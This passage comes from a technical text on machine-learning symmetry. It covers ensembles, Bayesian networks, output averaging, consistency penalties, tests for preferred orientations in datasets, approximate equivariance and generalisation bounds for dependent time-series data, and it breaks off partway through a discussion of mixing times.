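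Obtaining a symmetry takes more computation with an ensemble than with output averaging. In the swap example, output averaging gives the same function $\cosh(t(x_1-x_2))$ from a single trained network, which it runs twice per prediction. For the four quarter-turns, output averaging takes four runs per prediction and makes the symmetry exact, while an ensemble needs many training runs and makes it only approximate. The theorems are most useful to people who already train ensembles for another reason, such as estimating how uncertain a prediction is.

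### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network stores a probability distribution for its weights, such as a mean and a variance for each one, and averages the predictions of sampled weights, so one training run can act as an ensemble. Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks*, extend the theory to such networks. They assume that the prior, the distribution chosen before seeing any data, is symmetric, and that the weight distribution belongs to a family closed under the group. Independent Gaussian weights meet the second condition if the group only reorders them. Under these assumptions, if the weight distribution starts out symmetric, gradient descent on fully augmented data keeps it symmetric, and the mean prediction is equivariant throughout training.

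This theorem also shows only that a symmetric network stays symmetric. The usual initialisation isn't symmetric, so Dong and colleagues tried imposing the symmetry at some point during training. Their best method trains a network with a quarter of the channels, then fills the full network with rotated copies of each filter. On 5,000 clothing images with all four rotations, ordinary augmented training reached 79.0% accuracy, and 92.7% of predictions matched the most common answer across the four rotations. Expanding the network after 20 passes through the data raised these figures to 80.4% and 96.6%. The remaining disagreement is partly sampling error, since each prediction averages a finite number of weight samples.

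With AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, imposing the symmetry earlier instead made the final network less equivariant. Dong and colleagues say this happens because the rescaling breaks the symmetry of the update. But quarter-turns only reorder the weights, and AdamW applies the same rule to every weight, so its updates on the full data should also respect the symmetry. A more likely cause is that the rescaling enlarges small random gradients, including those that push the weights away from symmetry.

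### Output averaging and the training distribution

Averaging a single augmented network's outputs over the orbit of each input makes the network invariant. For a convex loss, the averaged network's loss on every copy is at most the original network's average loss over the orbit. The guarantee does not extend to accuracy, because classification error is not convex. Suppose there are two classes, and the right class's logit is 0.1 higher than the wrong one's on three copies of an image and 1 lower on the fourth. The mean margin is $-0.175$, so the averaged network is wrong on all four copies, where the original was wrong on one. The average cross-entropy loss still falls, from 0.81 to 0.78.

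Lyle and colleagues show that averaging also tightens PAC-Bayes bounds. These bounds apply to a learner that returns a probability distribution over models, and they grow with the KL divergence between that distribution and a prior. Averaging each model's outputs transforms both distributions in the same way, which cannot increase the divergence between them. The guarantee for convex losses also favours averaging.

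Lyle and colleagues also show that the invariance a network learns from augmentation can fail outside the training distribution. The unconstrained four-station layer failed in this way on a map unlike its training maps, and Gerken and Kessel measured this kind of failure in their experiment with digits.

How far a learned symmetry extends also depends on the architecture. Transformers, now common in large molecular models trained with augmentation, learn some symmetries more easily than others. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained a small transformer to classify three-dimensional shapes given as sets of points. It learned invariance to shifts, rotations and changes of scale from few transformed copies of each shape. Combinations of these were harder to learn. For groups that include shears and uneven stretching, it needed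 many more copies and was still less accurate.

The transformer also stayed largely invariant to shifts, rotations and changes of scale larger than any in its training data. DeepSets, a simpler network that processes each point separately and pools the results, did little better than random guessing on larger shifts. The way a transformer compares points is a plausible explanation for its results on rotations. It gives each pair of points a score $x_i^\top B x_j$, where $B$ is a learned matrix. If $B$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, which rotation does not change. A network that learns such a $B$ from a few rotations therefore computes the same scores under every rotation. In a network trained on 16 rotated copies of each shape, these scores barely changed when the researchers rotated new shapes. However,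 the new shapes came from the same collection as the training shapes, so the experiment did not test the failure that Lyle and colleagues describe.

### Penalising inconsistent answers

Augmented training asks for the right answer on each copy. A consistency penalty asks directly for matching answers:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{g\in S}\big\|f_\theta(gx_i) - g f_\theta(x_i)\big\|^2\Big].$$

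A small regression shows why this can use the same copies better. Predict average rainfall from four independent temperatures, one per station, and add a single quarter-turned copy of each map. The target is invariant, so the true coefficients are equal. With $n$ large, the excess risks are approximately:

| Training | Excess risk |
|---|---|
| Original maps only | $4\sigma^2/n$ |
| Least squares on originals and copies | $2\sigma^2/n$ |
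| Very large consistency penalty | $\sigma^2/n$ |

The penalty makes the coefficients unchanged by a quarter-turn, so all four are equal and there is only one number to estimate. Repeated quarter-turns generate all four rotations, so one rotated copy of the data is enough for the penalty to enforce the full symmetry. Least squares on the pooled data averages the noise over only two orientations, and would need all four rotations to match the penalty.

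Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, prove for linear regression that the consistency penalty uses data more efficiently than training on augmented copies, and find an advantage even when the augmentations change some labels. They also report better results for the penalty with an image network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The penalty has a strength $\lambda$ that must be tuned. It applies only to the training inputs and their copies, so a flexible network can satisfy it and still be inconsistent on unfamiliar inputs.

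### An experiment with a known symmetry

In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate*, Ahmed Adly tested how much knowing the exact symmetry group reduces the data a neural network needs. Each input is a point in a flat ring, and its label depends on its angle in a pattern of $n$ petals that repeats every $360/n$ degrees. Adly flipped 5% of the labels at random. All the networks had 1,185 weights.

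The equivariant model ran the network on all $n$ rotated copies of a point and averaged the outputs. A wrong-group control did the same with rotations spaced at 0.7 times the correct angle. It had the same computing cost, but the averaging did not match the symmetry of the task. Adly tried training sets from 50 to 6,400 points, doubling the size each time. For each model, he recorded the smallest one at which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy:

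| Petals | Correct rotations | No symmetry | Wrong rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 800 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 800 |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | not reached |

With 12 petals the correct symmetry saved a factor of 16, close to the group size of 12. Adly summarises the trend by a slope, which is 1 if the saving grows in proportion to $n$, and finds 1.28. But a smaller replication with new random seeds gave 0.47, and allowing for variation between seeds widened its interval to between $-0.63$ and 1.72. In the replication, the saving at 12 petals was only a factor of two. Adly calls the study exploratory, partly because he chose this way of measuring the slope after seeing the data.

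Adly considers the harm from the wrong rotations his most reliable finding. However, the confidence interval he gives for it compares the wrong rotations with the correct ones, and the interval comparing them with the network without symmetry includes zero. Both intervals are for slopes, which measure how the effect grows with $n$. The table is more direct evidence of harm. With three to eight petals, the wrong rotations required at least four times as much data as no symmetry, and with 12 petals they missed the target at every size tried.

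In the main run, Adly's augmented model never reached 80% accuracy with three or more petals. In the replication, he also averaged the model's outputs over the $n$ rotations at test time, and its accuracy was then identical to the equivariant model's after every pass through the data in all 245 runs compared.

The match follows from how he trained it. His augmented model averages the network's outputs over the copies first and then computes the loss on the average:

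$$\ell\Big(\frac1n\sum_g f_\theta(gx),\,y\Big) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \frac1n\sum_g \ell\big(f_\theta(gx),\,y\big).$$

The left-hand side is the training loss of the equivariant model, so the two models have the same weights at every training step and differ only in how they make predictions at test time. Ordinary augmentation uses the right-hand side. The difference between the two losses also explains the poor results without averaging at test time. If the outputs on four copies of a point with a positive label are 9, $-5$, $-5$ and 5, their average is 1, which has the correct sign, and the left-hand loss is small, but a prediction from a single copy is wrong half the time. Ordinary augmentation would penalise both outputs of $-5$ heavily, so the failure of Adly's model is not evidence that ordinary augmentation fails on this task.

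The identity also depends on the architecture. Adly's equivariant model is a plain network whose final outputs are averaged, so averaging can reproduce it. A network that shares weights within every layer, like the four-station layer with its repeating pattern of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, also restricts its hidden features. Averaging a plain network's final outputs makes them symmetric but doesn't restrict its hidden features.

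## Data and tasks that break the symmetry

Most of the data savings described so far depend on transformed inputs being as likely as the originals and on the right answers following the symmetry exactly. Many datasets violate the first condition, and many tasks violate the second.

### A classifier test for preferred orientations

Lawrence and colleagues measure distributional symmetry breaking by training a small network to tell original examples from transformed ones. They leave half of a dataset as it is, apply a random transformation from $G$ to each example in the other half, and use the network's accuracy on held-out examples as the measure. If all orientations are equally likely, no classifier can beat 50%.

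For a finite group, even the best classifier makes mistakes, because a random transformation sometimes returns an example to a usual orientation. Take a single orbit with $r$ members, and let $\theta_i$ be the probability of member $i$ in the original data. In the transformed half, every member has probability $1/r$. The best classifier picks the half in which the member is more likely, so its accuracy is

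$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^r \max\!\big(\theta_i, \tfrac1r\big) = 1 - \frac12\sum_{i=1}^r \min\!\big(\theta_i,\tfrac1r\big).$$

The two sides are equal because the larger and smaller of two numbers add up to their sum, and the sum of $\theta_i + 1/r$ over the orbit is 2. If only one member ever occurs, the minima add up to $1/r$. With $r = |G|$ the ceiling is therefore

$$1 - \frac{1}{2|G|},$$

or 0.875 for the four quarter-turns. Suppose every wind map shows a westerly. A quarter of the randomly turned maps still show a westerly, and they make up an eighth of all the maps. The best classifier calls every westerly map an original and is wrong on that eighth. If westerlies and easterlies are equally common and no other winds occur, the ceiling is 0.75.

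For all rotations in three dimensions, the maximum accuracy is 100% whether the data have one, two or ten preferred orientations. High accuracy therefore does not mean that every object has the same orientation.

An accuracy near 50% does not prove that the data are symmetric. Lawrence and colleagues give the example of two interleaved spirals, where the task is to say which spiral a point belongs to. One spiral lies at height 0 and the other at height 1, and the group swaps the two heights. Each point occurs at only one height, so the data are as asymmetric as possible. But a network can recognise a swapped point only if it knows which spiral the point is on. The small test network did not learn this, so its accuracy was 50%. With both spirals at height 0, it reached 75%, the maximum for a group of two.

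### What the test shows on standard datasets

The test gave high values on every benchmark that Lawrence and colleagues tried. They used quarter-turns for MNIST and all three-dimensional rotations for the rest.

| Dataset | Contents | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 87.5% |
| ModelNet40 | 3D models of objects in 40 categories | 92.5% |
| QM9 | About 133,000 small organic molecules | 97.6% |
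| QM7b | 7,211 small organic molecules | 89.9% |
| Revised MD17, aspirin | Simulated motion of one molecule | 97.9% |
| Revised MD17, ethanol | Simulated motion of one molecule | 79.8% |
| OC20, attached molecule only | Molecules on catalyst surfaces | 96.5% |
| OC20, with the surface | Molecules on catalyst surfaces | 99.3% |

The asymmetry often comes from ordinary choices in preparing the data. The makers of the usual version of ModelNet40 aligned its objects, the program that generated the QM9 molecules can align them automatically, and every catalyst surface in OC20 lies in the same plane.

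Lawrence and colleagues then trained networks of about 800,000 weights on ModelNet40, QM9 and QM7b, and a smaller network on MNIST. They ran only the classifier test on revised MD17 and OC20, so there is no evidence about accuracy on those datasets. The molecular rows below show average errors, so lower is better.

| Task | Plain training, usual test set | Augmented training, usual test set | Equivariant network | Plain training, rotated test set |
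|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, accuracy | 98.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% | 40.7% |
| ModelNet40, accuracy | 78.1% | 62.0% | 60.1% | 16.9% |
| QM9, size of dipole moment | 0.275 | 0.245 | 0.131 | 0.471 |
| QM9, heat capacity | 0.143 | 0.146 | 0.110 | 0.210 |
| QM7b, dipole vector | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.041 | 0.161 |

On ModelNet40, augmentation lowered one transformer's accuracy on the usual test set by 16 points and a larger transformer's by about 8, so the size of the loss depends on the network. On MNIST, the loss was about one point. On the molecules, symmetry often helped even though the training and test sets had the same preferred orientations.

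The last column shows how much worse plain training does when the test set does not share those orientations. A quarter of the randomly turned MNIST digits are still upright. If the plain network classifies these as well as before, it gets only about 21% of the rest right. The augmented networks scored almost the same on rotated and unrotated test sets, for example 62.4% and 62.0% on ModelNet40.

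The QM9 results are more mixed than the summary by Lawrence and colleagues suggests, which reports improvements on nearly all properties. Augmentation alone clearly reduced the error on four of the 12 properties and made little difference or raised it slightly on the rest. There is better evidence for symmetry from a network that averaged its outputs over five random rotations in both training and testing, which had a lower mean error than the plain network on 10 of the 12. The equivariant network had about twice the plain network's error on four energy properties, though its results varied widely between runs.

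### When the orientation predicts the answer

These differences seem to depend on whether an object's orientation helps predict its label. QM9 has stronger preferred orientations than ModelNet40, so preferred orientations alone do not explain the differences. To test for a link between orientation and label, Lawrence and colleagues use a small untrained equivariant network to assign an orientation to each object, and a second network to predict the label from that orientation alone. They compare the second network's performance with its performance after random rotations have removed any such link.

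On ModelNet40, the second network was 12.5% accurate, compared with 8.9% after random rotations. On three QM9 properties, orientation reduced the error by only 2% to 5%. In a deliberately extreme case, each QM7b molecule was turned so that its dipole moment pointed along the vertical axis, and orientation then cut the error by a factor of about 3.5. A plain network's error on the dipole fell from 0.100 to 0.037, slightly below the equivariant network's 0.041, because the pose already gave the dipole's direction.

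This explains why symmetry does little harm on molecules, but not why it helps. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that small fragments of a molecule occur in many orientations even when whole molecules do not. Their classifier could tell rotated from unrotated QM9 fragments only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for whole molecules. An equivariant network, or one trained on rotated copies, could then learn each fragment once and recognise it in every orientation. No experiment has yet separated this explanation from others, such as augmentation making a small dataset harder to overfit.

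The trained classifier can also choose the augmentations. In a small experiment with 1,000 MNIST images, Lawrence and colleagues kept only the rotations that the classifier judged likely to be in the original data. This came close to the better of full augmentation and no augmentation, whether the images were upright, all rotated, or rotated only for certain digits. They advise caution about using symmetry only if the training and test data share preferred orientations that predict the labels. If the model must work in other orientations, they recommend an equivariant method.

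### Regression with asymmetric inputs

In linear regression, asymmetric inputs can do harm even when the target is exactly invariant. Lawrence and colleagues keep the earlier model, $y = x^\top\beta + \varepsilon$ with $g\beta = \beta$, but let the Gaussian inputs have any covariance matrix $\Sigma$. With $n > d+1$ examples and no ridge penalty, plain least squares and augmentation each have the same excess risk as they do with symmetric inputs. Rescaling or mixing the features doesn't change the least-squares predictions, so $\Sigma$ drops out. Augmentation always helps here because it fits fewer coefficients without excluding the true ones.

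Output averaging has no such protection. Its excess risk does depend on $\Sigma$:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n-d-1}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma^{-1}P_0\Sigma P_0\big).$$

Suppose rainfall depends on the sum of the temperatures at two stations, one inland in the east and one on the coast in the west, so swapping the two temperatures doesn't change the rainfall. The eastern temperature has variance 1 and the western one 0.01. With 103 maps and noise variance 1, the errors in the fitted coefficients have standard deviations of about 0.1 for the eastern temperature and 1 for the western one. The large western error barely affects predictions, because the western temperature hardly changes. Averaging the model's outputs over the swap replaces both coefficients with their mean, which has an error of about 0.5. Predictions get worse, because this error now multiplies the eastern temperature, which varies much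 more.

| Method | Maps like the training maps | Maps with the stations swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain least squares | 0.020 | 1.000 |
| Output averaging | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| Augmentation | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

On maps like the training maps, averaging multiplies the risk by almost 13, and this factor grows without limit as the western variance shrinks. On swapped maps, averaging reduces the risk to about a quarter. Both results are consistent with the earlier guarantee, which bounds the averaged model's risk by the mean of the plain model's risks on the two kinds of map, here 0.51. Theorems in which averaging never raises the risk compare risks on a symmetric distribution. For example, *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) proves that making a model symmetric cannot raise its risk when the data and the model class share the symmetry.

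### More parameters than examples

Augmentation can also hurt when a model has more coefficients than training examples and training returns the shortest coefficient vector that fits the data. In that case, a non-invariant feature can be useful if it is correlated with an invariant one.

Suppose the features are moisture, northward wind and pressure, each averaged over the map and measured as a deviation from normal with variance 1. Rainfall depends on moisture alone. In this region, northward winds bring wet air, so the wind deviation always equals the moisture deviation, while pressure is independent of both. There is a single training map, on which the deviations of all three features and of rainfall are 1.

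Training without augmentation gives the coefficients $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. On a new map with moisture $m$ and pressure $p$, it predicts $(2m+p)/3$, with a mean squared error of 0.22. Augmentation with half-turns adds a copy of the map with the wind reversed. The shortest vector that fits both maps is $(\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12)$, and the error rises to 0.50. The wind was a second reading of the moisture, so it strengthened the useful signal relative to the irrelevant pressure, but augmentation made it unusable.

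Rotating the test maps by 180° makes the wind point the wrong way for the moisture. On these maps, the plain model's error is 1.11, while the augmented model's is still 0.50.

Lawrence and colleagues analyse a larger model of this kind, in which 50 strong directions each mix one invariant and one non-invariant feature equally. There are 100 examples and 500 features, 200 of them invariant. As the remaining directions become very weak, both methods recover the signal, but augmentation has more variance. With noise variance 0.25, their formulas give an excess risk of about 0.31 for plain training and 0.50 for augmentation. Both models have more coefficients than examples, so they fit the noise in the labels exactly. The plain model can spread that noise thinly over 450 weak directions, while the augmented model can use only 150. In simulations, augmentation had a higher excess risk when the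 correlations were strong.

Augmentation can fail in this regime even if the inputs are perfectly symmetric. Least squares is unstable when the number of coefficients is close to the number of examples, and augmentation can bring the two close together. For example, with 100 examples, 500 uncorrelated features of which 101 are invariant, noise variance 0.25 and $\|\beta\| = 1$, the asymptotic formulas give an excess risk of about 0.86 for plain training and 25 for augmentation. A well-chosen ridge penalty removes this spike, so the instability is a weaker argument against augmentation than the correlated features are.

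The theory does not predict the results on QM9, where using symmetry mostly helped even though the inputs are very asymmetric. It shows that using symmetry can do harm when correlations are strong, but measuring those correlations in a trained network's features is much harder than running the classifier test.

### Classification and the three settings of Shao, Montasser and Blum

For classification, Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, ask how many examples a learner needs to reach an error of at most $\epsilon$ on the original data distribution. They assume that the true label is the same across the orbit of every example in the data. The answer depends on what the available classifiers can do:

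- In the invariantly realisable setting, some classifier in the class is right on all the original data and all the transformed copies.
- In the relaxed realisable setting, some classifier is right on all the original data but may be wrong on copies that never occur naturally, such as upside-down cars.
- In the agnostic setting, every classifier in the class may make errors on the original data.

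The VC dimension, the usual measure of a class's complexity, is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Shao and colleagues add two versions that take orbits into account. The dimension across orbits, $\mathrm{VC}_{ao}$, requires the inputs to come from different orbits. The dimension of orbits, $\mathrm{VC}_o$, also requires each labelling to be constant on every orbit involved. Hence $\mathrm{VC}_o \le \mathrm{VC}_{ao} \le \mathrm{VC}$. If the inputs are eight rotations of each of 100 upright images, a network that can label all 800 freely has a VC dimension of 800, and both orbit dimensions are 100.

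In the invariantly realisable setting, augmentation needs on the order of $\mathrm{VC}_{ao}/\epsilon$ examples, ignoring logarithms. Shao and colleagues prove that for any class there is a group with $\mathrm{VC}_{ao} \le 5$ for which every learner that doesn't know the group, including plain training, needs on the order of $\mathrm{VC}/\epsilon$. Augmentation can therefore reduce the number of examples needed by an arbitrarily large factor.

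Augmentation is still not optimal in this setting, because the best possible learner needs only about $\mathrm{VC}_o/\epsilon$ examples. For example, suppose the inputs are the numbers 1 to 20 and their negatives, and flipping the sign never changes the label of a natural input. Each classifier in the class labels exactly ten of the positive numbers as 1 and everything else as 0. The data contain only the ten positive numbers that the true classifier labels 0. After seeing four of them, augmentation must return a classifier from the class, which has to label ten of the 16 unseen positive numbers as 1. If it picks at random, it mislabels an average of 3.75 of the ten natural inputs.

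A learner that applies the symmetry to the test input needs no training data. Every classifier labels $-7$ as 0, and 7 has the same label as $-7$, so the label of 7 must be 0. Augmentation applies the symmetry only to the training inputs. The optimal algorithm checks, for each test input, which labellings could be constant on its orbit, and this gives some support to methods that adjust a model at test time.

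In the relaxed realisable setting, augmentation can be worse than plain training. In an example from Shao and colleagues, photographs show land birds on land and water birds on water, and the transformation swaps the background. The hypothesis class contains only two rules, "water background means water bird" and its reverse. Plain training needs one labelled photograph to pick the right rule. After augmentation, every bird appears on both backgrounds with the same label, so each rule is right on exactly half of the copies and the learner cannot tell from them which is correct. If the population has $2d$ photographs, any learner that sees only the augmented set needs on the order of $d$ examples.

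The same limit applies to equivariant networks. Gradient descent gives an equivariant network the same weights whichever copy of each example it sees, so its training cannot use the difference between originals and copies. Shao and colleagues prove that the optimal number of examples is about $\mathrm{VC}_{ao}/\epsilon$ in this setting and about $\mathrm{VC}_{ao}/\epsilon^2$ in the agnostic setting. They also prove that a learner must be able to tell originals from copies to achieve either number in general.

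These results measure error only on the original distribution, where a rule based on the background is always right. That rule is wrong on every photograph of a water bird on land. If the test set may include such photographs, the two-rule class is the wrong class, and plain training's quick success is misleading.

### Answers that follow the symmetry only roughly

When the correct answers break the symmetry, an exactly equivariant model has an error that more data cannot remove. The petal experiment, which averaged over wrongly spaced rotations, was an extreme case. Usually the symmetry nearly holds, and the designer must choose how much of it to impose.

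Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, describe a model class with two numbers, $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$. A model respects a transformation if applying it changes the model's loss by at most the tolerance $\epsilon$, and $\lambda$ is the fraction of the group that every model in the class respects. Approximate equivariance means $\lambda = 1$ with $\epsilon > 0$, as in forecasters with slightly relaxed weight sharing. Partial equivariance means $\lambda < 1$, as in a network that respects rotations only up to 30 degrees.

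For a finite group and enough data, their bound on the total error is, up to constants and a term that doesn't depend on the symmetry,

$$2\epsilon + \big(\max\{C\lambda^{1/d_G} - \epsilon,\,0\}\big)^2 + \frac{C_1}{\sqrt{n\lambda}},$$

where $d_G$ is a measure of the group's dimension, equal to about 1 for evenly spaced rotations of the plane. The last term is the generalisation error, which falls as the model respects more of the group. The squared term bounds the approximation error, which rises with $\lambda$. With $\epsilon = 0$ and $d_G = 1$, the bound is smallest at

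$$\lambda^* = \left(\frac{C_1}{4C^2\sqrt n}\right)^{2/5}.$$

In the illustration with $C = C_1 = 0.04$, the best fraction falls from 0.33 with 10,000 examples to 0.13 with a million, so more data favours less symmetry.

Petrache and Trivedi conclude that a model does best when its symmetry matches that of the data. Their final bound supports this less directly than it seems, because the constant $C$ depends on how sharply the correct answer can change from one input to another, not on how far it departs from the symmetry. Minimising the bound therefore gives $\lambda < 1$ for large $n$ even if the task is exactly symmetric, when full equivariance would not reduce accuracy. An earlier step of their proof includes a measure of the mismatch, but the simplification that follows removes it. Petrache and Trivedi do not expect the value of $\lambda^*$ to be sharp, and they note that the theory does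 not cover reorderings of many items.

### A case with an exact answer

Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *The Symmetry Budget*, calculate the risk itself in a linear model, which the layer with four temperature inputs and four outputs illustrates. It has 16 weights without symmetry, 8 if it must respect half-turns, and 4 if it must respect all quarter-turns. Suppose the true matrix is an equivariant one plus a deviation whose squared entries add up to $\varepsilon^2$, in a random direction. The deviation lies in the 12 dimensions that the equivariant layer lacks. The half-turn layer can represent 4 of these 12, so on average it misses two-thirds of $\varepsilon^2$. Each fitted weight adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to the risk. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.1$, the risks are:

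| Examples | No symmetry | Half-turns | All quarter-turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.267 | 0.200 | 0.167 |
| 120 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 240 | 0.067 | 0.100 | 0.117 |

The half-turn layer is never strictly the best. Removing a weight saves $\sigma^2/n$ and costs $\varepsilon^2/12$ on average, so it pays to remove either all 12 or none. For a layer with $d$ inputs and outputs, the switch comes at

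$$n^* = \frac{\sigma^2 d(d-1)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The full formula has a small extra term. The formula and the proof show that this term is concave, although the main text calls it convex. The conclusion therefore stands, whereas a convex term would leave room for an intermediate optimum. In simulations with 12 positions on a ring, the predicted layer was best in all 60 combinations of sample size and deviation. The measured switching point scaled as $\varepsilon^{-1.92}$, close to the predicted $\varepsilon^{-2}$.

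Enforcing only part of a symmetry is useful when the target deviates from the full symmetry in a structured way. Mohammad and colleagues built a target on the ring that was far from symmetric under single steps but almost symmetric under steps of three. The fully equivariant layer was best up to about 50 examples, the layer that respected steps of three was best from 80 to 2,500, and the unconstrained layer was best from 5,000. In the earlier estimate of the eastern temperature, using half-turns was likewise best with 100 maps because the western mean was closer to the eastern mean than the other two were.

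The ranking also switched for two-layer nonlinear networks. With a deviation of 0.4, the equivariant network had the lower error with 800 examples (0.024 against 0.032) but the higher error with 3,200 (0.023 against 0.011). The researchers present this only as a check that the switch also occurs outside the linear model. Applying the formula to a real dataset would first require estimating the deviation, which they leave as an open problem.

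### Rough symmetry and unfamiliar orientations

The threshold $n^*$ assumes test inputs from the training distribution. If the test inputs are rotated, an equivariant model $f$ keeps a guarantee even when the true answer $f^*$ follows the symmetry only roughly. For transformations that preserve lengths,

$$\|f(gx) - f^*(gx)\| \le \|f(x) - f^*(x)\| + \|g f^*(x) - f^*(gx)\|.$$

The last term is the equivariance error of the task. If an equivariant forecaster is wrong by 0.5 metres per second on a westerly map, and hills make the true wind depart from the symmetry by 0.2, its error on the rotated map is at most 0.7. An unconstrained model has no such bound, however much westerly data it was trained on.

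Wang tested this by training equivariant and plain models on a narrow wedge of orientations in a simulated world, whose symmetry he broke by varying amounts along one fixed axis. When tested on all orientations, the equivariant model had the lower error in at least 24 of 25 combinations of symmetry breaking and training-set size. With no symmetry breaking and 512 training examples, the plain model's error was 2.25, about five times the equivariant model's and worse than predicting no change. The plain model's error had risen from 1.70 as the number of training examples grew, with the number of training steps held fixed.

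*Certified World Models* (2026) found a limit to this advantage by simulating motion in a round bowl and then stretching the bowl in one direction. With the round bowl, the equivariant model's error outside the wedge of directions used in training was 68 to 320 times smaller than the plain model's. The equivariant model's error grew smoothly as the bowl became less round. Once the measured asymmetry passed a threshold between 0.01 and 0.06, depending on the random seed, the plain model was more accurate even outside the wedge.

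## Time series: where the i.i.d. analysis breaks

Most of the guarantees so far assume i.i.d. examples. A weather record breaks this assumption because today's map resembles yesterday's and the climate may be changing. The standard proof of a generalisation bound uses the assumption in three steps, each of which needs a replacement for time series.

### The proof for independent examples

Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1. Let $\hat R_S(f)$ be the average loss of a model $f$ on the training sample $S = (z_1,\dots,z_n)$, and let

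$$\Phi(S) = \sup_f\big[R(f) - \hat R_S(f)\big]$$

be the largest amount by which the training loss understates the risk of any model in the class. A limit on $\Phi$ applies to whichever model training returns.

The proof starts by turning the risk into a training loss. Imagine a second sample $S'$ of $n$ fresh examples. They come from the same distribution as the test data, so $R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\hat R_{S'}(f)$. Writing $\ell_f(z)$ for the loss of $f$ on $z$, it follows that

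$$\mathbb{E}\,\Phi(S) \le \mathbb{E}\,\sup_f\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[\ell_f(z_i') - \ell_f(z_i)\big].$$

Because $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are independent draws from the same distribution, swapping them leaves the joint distribution of the two samples unchanged but reverses the sign of the $i$-th term. We can therefore multiply every term by a random sign, and the right-hand side is at most twice the Rademacher complexity.

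It remains to show that $\Phi$ is close to its mean. Replacing one example changes $\Phi$ by at most $1/n$, and McDiarmid's inequality limits how far such a function of independent variables can stray. Applying it twice, the second time to replace the expected complexity with its value $\hat{\mathcal R}_S$ on the actual sample, gives the bound with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$R(f) \le \hat R_S(f) + 2\hat{\mathcal R}_S + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

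With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is 0.04.

Suppose a region alternates between wet and dry spells, and each day the current spell continues with probability 0.99. If the record starts in a dry spell, the expected loss over its first weeks differs from the long-run risk, so the opening step fails. Replacing one day in the middle of a dry spell with a wet day gives a sequence that this climate would rarely produce, so the swap fails too. A record of 10,000 days contains only about 100 changes of spell, so each change affects about 100 examples, and McDiarmid's inequality no longer applies.

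### Discrepancy: when the future differs from the past

Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, replace the equality between risk and expected training loss with a term that measures how far it fails. Let $Z_t$ be the input and answer at time $t$, let $f$ now stand for the loss of a model, and let $q_t$ be the weight that training gives to time $t$. The discrepancy is

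$$\mathrm{disc}(q) = \sup_f\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[f(Z_{T+1})\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_T\big] - \sum_{t=1}^T q_t\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(Z_t)\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_{t-1}\big]\Big).$$

The first expectation is the risk at the next step, given the past. For i.i.d. data and weights that sum to 1, the discrepancy is zero.

Good weights can make the discrepancy zero for dependent data as well. If today is dry, tomorrow is dry with probability 0.99, whereas about half the days in the whole record are wet. Putting equal weight on the roughly 5,000 past days that followed a dry day, and none on the others, removes the discrepancy but leaves a smaller sample.

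The discrepancy also depends on the models. Kuznetsov and Mohri give the example of a walker on a ring of positions who steps backwards with probability $p$ and forwards otherwise. Each model predicts a weighted average of the two neighbouring positions. Its error depends only on the direction of the step, so the discrepancy is zero wherever the walker is. A general distance between probability distributions would be large, because the next position is one of two while the past positions cover the ring.

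Symmetry can have the same effect. Suppose tomorrow's map comes from a rotated version of the distribution behind the past maps, and the loss doesn't change under rotation. An equivariant model then has the same risk on both distributions, so the discrepancy over equivariant models is zero, though it can be large over unconstrained models.

Nobody can calculate the discrepancy from the record alone, because it depends on a step that has not happened yet. Kuznetsov and Mohri assume that the distribution has changed little over the last $s$ steps, and split the discrepancy into two parts. The first, the gap between the weighted past and the last $s$ steps, involves only observed data, so it can be estimated from the losses. The second, the gap between the last $s$ steps and the next one, must be assumed small, because the record cannot show a change that happens after it ends, such as someone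 moving a weather station tonight.

Their analysis also bounds the gap that remains. If the conditional distribution changes by at most $\gamma$ per step in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the gap is at most $\gamma(s+1)/2$ for losses between 0 and 1. A short window makes this small but leaves few examples. Taking $\gamma = 0.001$ and a sampling error of $1/\sqrt s$ for illustration:

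| Recent steps used | Drift | Sampling error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.316 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.051 | 0.100 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.032 | 0.53 |

The best window has about $\gamma^{-2/3}$ steps, and its total error is proportional to $\gamma^{1/3}$. Kuznetsov and Mohri cite a lower bound by Barve and Long with the same cube-root dependence on $\gamma$, so under steady drift no method can reduce the error to zero by using a longer record.

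### Mixing: what dependence costs

The mixing time is the number of steps until a process's state barely depends on where it started. In the wet and dry example, the probability that it is dry $t$ days after a dry day is $\frac12 + \frac12(0.98)^t$. This probability takes 194 days to come within 0.01 of one half.

Correlation reduces the information in an average. If the correlation between days $k$ steps apart is $\lambda^k$, the average of $n$ days is about as accurate as the average of

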